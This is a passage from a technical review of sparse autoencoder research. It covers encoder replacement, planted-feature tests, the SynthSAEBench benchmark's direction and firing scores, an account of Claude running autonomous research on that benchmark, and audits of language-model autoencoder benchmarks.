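In a language model, the experimenter can still freeze a dictionary and replace the encoder, but can only check how well the new codes reconstruct the activations. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks one latent at a time, like Matching Pursuit, but after each pick it recalculates the strengths of all the latents chosen so far.

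Replacing the encoder reduced the relative reconstruction error from 0.343 to 0.270 for an ordinary autoencoder on the small language model Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents of which 64 fire. The study mainly examines a TopK autoencoder in which each decoder direction has only a few non-zero coordinates, to save storage. With seven non-zero coordinates out of 512, replacing the encoder reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.458.

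Mendoza-Smith also tested an intermediate version that picks all 64 latents at once and then refits their strengths. About 82% of its latents matched the encoder's, and its error was 0.546, only about a fifth of the total improvement. The rest required picking latents step by step, with the contributions of earlier ones removed. This suggests that the encoder's choice of latents was a larger problem than the strengths it gave them.

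The gain depended heavily on the dictionary. On Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the encoder raised the share of the model's predictive performance that survived reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.726 for the dictionary with seven non-zero coordinates, but only from 0.767 to 0.772 for an ordinary dictionary with 240 latents in 2,048 dimensions. With far fewer latents than dimensions, the directions can be nearly orthogonal, so better inference may have little interference to remove.

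These results show that replacing a one-pass encoder can improve reconstruction, but not that the replacement codes are closer to the model's true features. A dictionary of mixed features can reconstruct better than the correct one when L0 is too low, and incorrect codes could likewise reconstruct better than correct ones. Replacing the encoder is also slow. The fastest version of the full procedure processed about 13,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

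Comparisons between whole methods are even less useful for locating the errors. On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classifiers trained on DL-FISTA codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that latents with an MLP encoder had a median automated-interpretation score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for ordinary latents. In both cases the methods had learned different dictionaries, so we can't tell whether the differences came from the encoder or the decoder.

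### Latents that never fire for their matched feature

One person ran a small test on planted data to look for the extreme case, a latent that has the right direction but never fires for its feature. They used the network described earlier, which compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. They matched each of those 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute decoder cosine, presented the feature alone in 500 inputs, and counted how often the latent fired. Seventeen of the 22 latents never fired in a TopK autoencoder with $k=13$. In a better autoencoder with $k=4$, two never fired, although their cosines were above 0.9999.

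The figure of 17 out of 22 is weaker evidence of encoder error than it seems, because most of those matches were poor. The $k=13$ autoencoder was deliberately bad, with 13 latents firing for fewer than two active features on average, and only about a tenth of its matches met the experimenter's standard of a cosine of at least 0.90. The write-up identifies only one of the 17 silent latents as meeting that standard, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others had the wrong decoder direction as well as failing to fire.

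The near-perfect matches have a different explanation, which the experimenter found after retraining the autoencoders with stricter controls on randomness. In the new $k=13$ autoencoder, 18 of the 22 features matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90, but three of those latents never fired for their matched feature. The $k=4$ autoencoder again had two such failures. All five involved pairs of planted features that point in almost exactly opposite directions. A single latent had a cosine of nearly 1 with one feature and nearly −1 with the other, so matching by absolute value assigned it to both. It fired whenever the first feature was present and never for the second, as expected when activations can't be negative.

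If the sign were kept, the experimenter would have to look for other latents that represent the opposite features. Such latents may well exist, since the autoencoder needs something else to reconstruct those features. The remaining doubtful case, with a cosine of about 0.92, counted as a silent match when the code ran on Windows but not on Linux, because tiny rounding differences changed the result.

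The method is still a useful first check. It takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the encoder, and a latent that never fires when its feature is alone has certainly failed somewhere. But it measures recall in the easiest setting, with no other features to interfere, and it can't detect false firings. The percentages are also too uncertain to apply elsewhere, because the retest had only 22 features and one training run for each of the two autoencoders. The TopK autoencoder with 100 features is better evidence that latents can have good directions but fire inaccurately, because its support scores come from inputs with ten features active at once.

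## Firing and direction scores on a benchmark with 16,384 planted features

A TopK autoencoder that learns 100 directions well but fires badly could be an isolated case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, scores many autoencoders on both direction and firing, using one much larger data set.

### The planted data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the benchmark's 16,384 features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree.

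The generator also adds weak correlations between features, on top of the hierarchy. For every input, it draws one normal variable per feature and activates the feature if the variable exceeds a threshold set by the feature's frequency. These variables are correlated because they share 25 random factors. With the published settings, the correlations between pairs of variables vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes two features that are each active on 0.6% of inputs occur together nearly 1.5 times as often as they would by chance.

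Chanin and Garriga-Alonso spaced the feature directions so that the average cosine between nearest neighbours is 0.15, about what they would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. That cosine grows very slowly with the number of features and doesn't depend on how many are active, so matching it doesn't ensure that the interference matches. On the benchmark, 34 equally strong features produce interference with a standard deviation of 0.21 times the strength of one feature. In Gemma-2-2b, which has 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.3 times if 200 equally strong features were active, roughly the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier work indicated for one of its layers. A real model could therefore be harder than the benchmark even if its closest feature directions overlap less.

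The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million inputs, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. The L1 and JumpReLU versions have no direct control over L0, so a controller adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reaches its target.

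### Scores by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish exact scores at two L0 values in the benchmark's documentation:

| | F1, L0 20 | F1, L0 25 | Decoder MCC, L0 20 | Decoder MCC, L0 25 | Explained variance, L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
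| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The standard deviation across seeds is below 0.005 for every F1 score, so nearly all these differences are real.

Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but has the lowest F1. Its latents fire less accurately than those of the L1 autoencoder, although their directions are clearly better. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka has the best direction and firing scores but reconstructs worse than every architecture except L1.

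Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 raises the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders by about 0.09 and lowers their decoder MCC by 0.01 or less. F1 is higher at 20 even though about 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. Absorption reduces the number of correct firings, so an autoencoder held to an L0 of 25 probably adds false firings to reach it. For Matryoshka autoencoders, which absorb less, F1 peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

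Across the whole range, a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, partly because the number of latents that fire limits both scores. With one latent for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, pooled recall is at most 0.60 at an L0 of 15, and pooled precision is at most 0.56 at an L0 of 45. Averages over latents can exceed these limits.

### The lead of the supervised probes

The best autoencoder reaches an F1 of 0.88, well below the 0.974 that supervised linear probes reach on the 4,096 most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the difference a genuine limitation of current architectures, but only the probes had tuned cut-offs.

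Tuning the cut-off probably raised the probes' scores a lot. Their training loss corrects for class imbalance by giving the few inputs with a rare feature as much total weight as the many without it. If the correction is complete, the default cut-off suits data in which the feature is present half the time, and it will produce far too many false alarms on the real data. To estimate the effect for a feature active on 0.6% of inputs, we can assume that the probe's readings are normally distributed with the same spread whether the feature is present or absent. A probe with the reported mean precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968 must then separate the two groups by about 5.5 standard deviations. With the cut-off halfway between them, its recall is 0.997 but its precision is only 0.68, for an F1 of 0.81. Untuned probes might therefore have scored below the best autoencoder.

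The latents have less to gain from tuning the cut-off. At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka autoencoder fires about as often as its features are active, so suppose a typical latent has a precision and a recall of 0.88. If a higher cut-off removed every false firing without losing any correct ones, its F1 would rise to 0.94, which closes at most about 0.06 of the 0.095 gap. The rest comes from missed firings. In practice some false firings will be stronger than some correct ones, so tuning would close less, perhaps a third of the gap.

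Tuning the latents' cut-offs on the same data as the probes' cut-offs would easily settle this question. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does something similar for language-model autoencoders, using labels from data sets of word prefixes, cities and biological species. For each labelled concept, it picks the latent and cut-off with the highest F1 on training data, then reports F1 on test data. Its scores aren't comparable with the benchmark's because it also uses the latents' activity to pair them with concepts.

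### Better directions, worse firing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the benchmark's settings one at a time, and in several experiments the direction and firing scores diverged. The clearest case is the experiment already mentioned, where a wider spread of feature strengths raised decoder MCC and lowered F1.

A wider spread of strengths produces many very strong occurrences and many weak ones. At a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the average squared strength is nearly five times that in the standard configuration, so the interference is about 2.2 times as large. About a quarter of the occurrences with nonzero strength are then weaker than two standard deviations of the interference, compared with almost none in the standard configuration. The encoder misses many of these weak occurrences, but the decoder can still learn the direction from the strong ones, which dominate the squared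 error. L1 autoencoders had the worst decoder MCC in the standard configuration but the best at the widest spreads, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

The two scores also change differently as L0 rises. In his audit of benchmarks, Chanin finds that F1 declines throughout for every architecture except Matryoshka, while decoder MCC rises gently or levels off. "Throughout" is slightly too strong, since Matching Pursuit's F1 is flat between L0 values of 20 and 25 in the documentation. Chanin explains that excess firing does little harm to decoder MCC as long as the encoder can still distinguish a feature's presence from its absence. But decoder MCC is computed only from the decoder's weights, so a high L0 can affect it only through what the decoder learns during training.

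A supplementary experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how misleading direction scores can be at a high L0. They ran four architectures on the benchmark's data with the settings from their own synthetic experiments, and scored the average cosine between planted directions and their nearest decoder directions:

| | $k=20$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
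| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Every architecture has better directions when 100 latents fire per input. But an average input has only 34 active features, so if each feature has one latent, at most about a third of those firings can be correct. Matryoshka also ranks last on directions here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first. The two groups used different settings and averaged cosines differently, so the rankings don't strictly conflict, but the difference makes it hard to call any architecture the best at learning directions.

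Stronger correlations between features had little effect. Explained variance rose for all but the Matryoshka autoencoders, F1 fell slightly, and decoder MCC showed no clear pattern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 (the standard configuration uses 0.1), but their generator shrinks all the shared factors whenever they would account for more than 99% of any feature's variable. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, this happens at a scale of about 0.13, so all higher settings produce essentially the same correlations, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The benchmark has therefore not tested strong correlations outside the hierarchy.

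### Matching Pursuit in a crowded space

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the crowding by putting the same number of features into 256 to 1,536 dimensions, and trained every autoencoder at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for four of the five architectures but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as Matching Pursuit's decoder MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlaps between directions to reconstruct the input without learning the planted features.

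This is plausible, because each pick is matched to whatever the earlier picks left unexplained. Even if that remainder is unrelated to every learned direction, one of the 4,096 directions will lie fairly close to it by chance. For random directions, the best cosine is about 0.24 in 256 dimensions, 0.14 in 768 and 0.10 in 1,536, so one accidental pick removes about 6%, 2% or 1% of the remainder's squared length. With 25 picks per input, accidental matches can contribute a lot to reconstruction in 256 dimensions. A one-pass encoder can't benefit from them in the same way, because it doesn't compute the remainder.

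Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest that more expressive encoders overfit easily, which might explain why one-pass encoders have been so hard to beat. Matching Pursuit is weak evidence for such a general claim. It picks a latent 25 times on every input, however many features are active, so it must fire falsely on inputs with few active features unless it picks the same latent more than once. Running it with the planted directions would show whether the problem lies in the inference or the learned dictionary. If its F1 were high with those directions, the problem would come from training the dictionary with Matching Pursuit, and other expressive encoders might avoid it.

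### Accurate firing with misaligned directions

The opposite combination also occurs. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a forum post from March 2026, Chanin describes letting the language model Claude run experiments on the benchmark largely by itself. Within about two days, the best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and decoder MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The autoencoder reached these scores without labels, so a high F1 on the benchmark doesn't require cut-offs tuned on labelled data.

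Several changes to training helped, such as starting with a large $k$ and lowering it gradually. The most interesting change gives the encoder a second look at the input:

$$h=W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad f=\operatorname{BatchTopK}(h),$$
$$r=x-b_{\text{dec}}-W_{\text{dec}}f,\qquad f'=\operatorname{BatchTopK}(h+0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}r).$$

The first line is an ordinary encoder. The second line computes $r$, what the first attempt left unexplained, and adds part of each latent's reading of $r$ to its original reading. If the encoder missed a feature, $r$ still contains that feature's direction, which raises the corresponding latent's reading. If a latent fired falsely, its contribution appears in $r$ with a minus sign, which lowers its reading. Claude adapted this from LISTA, a 2010 method that trains a network to imitate a few steps of an iterative sparse coding algorithm.

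One correction worked best. Chanin reports that using more than three made the autoencoder track the planted features less well, even though it explained more variance. He suspects overfitting, as with Matching Pursuit. Another possible cause is an error in the procedure printed in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. In the second round, it subtracts the new reconstruction from the old remainder instead of from the input. This removes both reconstructions from the remainder, leaving something close to the input with its sign reversed. The error has no effect with a single correction. If the code Chanin ran does the same, the trials with several corrections were not a fair test of iterative inference.

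A reader of the post had set Claude agents the same task and reached an F1 of 0.989 by pruning false firings after encoding. For every firing latent, the method computes

$$s_j=v_j^\top(x-\hat{x})+f_j\,\|v_j\|^2$$

and switches the latent off if $s_j$ is below a threshold. This is the latent's reading after subtracting everything that the other latents contribute. In the small example with $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$, suppose only feature 3 is active, at strength 1, and the encoder fires latent 3 at 1 and latent 2 falsely at 0.3. Latent 2 scores 0 and latent 3 scores 0.76, so a threshold between these values removes only the false firing.

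Pruning removed about a third of all firings. It can't restore a missed firing, so a mean F1 of 0.989 after pruning implies a mean recall of at least 0.978 before it. That encoder was already detecting nearly every occurrence of its features, and its errors were mostly false alarms. The F1 after pruning also exceeds the linear probes' 0.974, as one might hope from a method that takes the other latents' firings into account.

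Another reader asked how latents could fire almost perfectly while their decoder directions were still so far off. Chanin replied that he had trained a decoder of width 4,096 directly on the true feature strengths, which is equivalent to having a perfect encoder, and its decoder MCC was only about 0.87. An autoencoder that scores 0.84 is therefore close to what training for reconstruction achieves at this width, even when every latent fires exactly when it should. Higher scores are possible, since the hand-built oracle has the same width and a decoder MCC of 1, but Chanin doubts that training could exceed 0.87 without a new reconstruction loss.

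The hierarchy explains some of the shortfall, through the same tilt as in hedging. If a parent feature has a latent and its four children don't, and each child is active on a quarter of the parent's occasions at about the same strength, the best direction is

$$v\propto d_{\text{parent}}+\tfrac14\,(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4),$$

which has a cosine of about 0.89 with the parent if the directions are nearly orthogonal. Counting down the benchmark's trees, about 1,700 of the 4,096 most frequent features have all four children outside that group. This would lower the average cosine only to about 0.96, so something else must account for most of the distance to 0.87, and the discussion doesn't identify it.

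As in the hedging experiments, this tilt needn't affect when latents fire. Chanin had expected a dictionary this narrow to limit F1 much more than it did.

The 0.97 calls for some caution because Claude made many attempts to improve the same score that the post reports, on a single synthetic data set. One commenter warned that this kind of search can raise the score by picking up on noise. Chanin agreed and suspects that much of the gain is specific to the benchmark. On language models, the second look with a weight of 0.3 seemed to break the autoencoder, and with lower weights he couldn't distinguish an improvement from noise.

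### Which language-model benchmarks track firing

Researchers can't compute decoder MCC or F1 in a language model, so it would be useful to know which of the available benchmarks comes closest to each. Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), tests this on the planted data with 35 autoencoders, one for each of the five architectures at each of seven L0 values. He built synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for language-model autoencoders, and compared their rankings of the autoencoders with the rankings from decoder MCC and F1.

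Sparse probing was one of the three. Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of four sibling features, switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than its three siblings. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on examples in which two features always occur together, then measures how far switching off one feature's latents removes the resulting bias. The table gives Chanin's rank correlations for features within the autoencoders' expected reach, the 4,096 most frequent:

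| Test | Latents used | Correlation with decoder MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing scores track decoder MCC much more closely than they track F1, although probing uses only the encoder's output. Chanin attributes this to the probe learning its own threshold. Suppose a latent's activation is around 4 when its feature is present and below 1.5 when it fires falsely. With a threshold of zero, every false firing lowers the latent's precision, and therefore its F1. The probe instead sets its threshold at about 2.5 and classifies every input correctly.

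The balance of the test data has a similar effect, which Chanin doesn't mention. His probing tasks contain equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature. If a feature is active on 0.6% of inputs, a latent that always fires for it but also fires just as strongly on 1% of the other inputs has a precision of 0.38 and an F1 of 0.55. On a balanced test, that latent classifies every positive example and 99% of the negative ones correctly, so its accuracy is 99.5% even without a better threshold. This helps explain why almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99% with 16 latents, while decoder MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A language-model test has the same weakness to some degree. On Gemma-2-2b, a random encoder with its threshold set to match the L0 of a trained autoencoder still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained one.

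Autoencoders whose latents fire more accurately tend to do worse on targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting (correlation −0.69). Chanin doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that siblings exclude one another, so a latent that cleanly detects one sibling is also good evidence against the other three. The ten latents that matter most to one classifier would then include its siblings' latents, and switching those off would damage the siblings' classifiers too. An autoencoder with less accurate latents might not lose points for this.

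The coefficient could still be specific to this set of autoencoders. The 35 come from only five architectures, so they are far from independent. Chanin also ran the tests on three variants of the planted data, with only five trained autoencoders each, but did not report correlations with F1. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation with decoder MCC of +0.90 on one variant and −0.10 on another. He considers this swing too large to be sampling noise in the tasks, but a rank correlation across five autoencoders has a standard error of roughly 0.5, so a difference this large is unsurprising.

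Chanin's other evidence against spurious correlation removal is stronger. At the standard setting, the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends avoiding both this test and targeted probe perturbation, and prefers a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. That is sensible advice for comparing dictionaries, but none of the three tests is a good substitute for F1 for measuring whether latents fire at the right times.

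### Limits and later use of the benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several limits of the planted data besides the assumption that every feature is a single direction. The correlations and trees are simplified, and the directions have no structure apart from random overlap. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur together or how crowded they are, so the settings are partly guesses. Real models may also have properties that no one has thought to include.

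They nevertheless write that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models, because it reproduces several known results. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on SAEBench. This supports using the benchmark to detect large differences between architectures, but it may not be reliable for more than that. The encoder with a second pass helped raise F1 to 0.97 on the planted data but then failed on language models.

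Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, use the benchmark to test BeFOND, a method with no encoder weights. For each input, it keeps a probability $r_j$ that latent $j$'s feature is active and adjusts the log-odds $u_j$ step by step. If the noise in every dimension has variance 1, their update becomes

$$\dot u_j=v_j^\top x-\sum_{i\neq j}(v_i^\top v_j)\,r_i-\tfrac12\|v_j\|^2-\beta\,(u_j-u_{0,j}).$$

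The first term is the usual reading. The second subtracts the interference expected from the other latents, in proportion to the current probability that their features are active. The last two terms keep the latent off unless there is enough evidence, and $u_{0,j}$ reflects how common its feature is. Unlike Matching Pursuit, BeFOND can always lower a latent's probability again in later steps.

Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND learns more accurate dictionaries than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders on the synthetic data, and detects rare features with few misses or false alarms. As the space becomes more crowded, BeFOND's advantage grows and Matching Pursuit's scores fall. This is evidence that iterative inference in general doesn't cause Matching Pursuit's failure. The study isn't an independent check on the benchmark, since Chanin co-wrote the study.

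They also prove that if a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no encoder with a single linear reading per latent can compute, for every noisy input, the exact probability that the feature is active. Like the earlier theorem about exact strengths, this leaves open how often such an encoder's output would fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

BeFOND's probabilities are never exactly zero, so the usual rule for computing the benchmark's F1 score would count every latent as firing on every input, and the experimenter has to choose a higher cut-off. Its latents also represent only whether a feature is present, not how strong it is. This suits features whose strengths mostly stay between 4 and 5, but could be a handicap on the version of the data where strengths vary widely.
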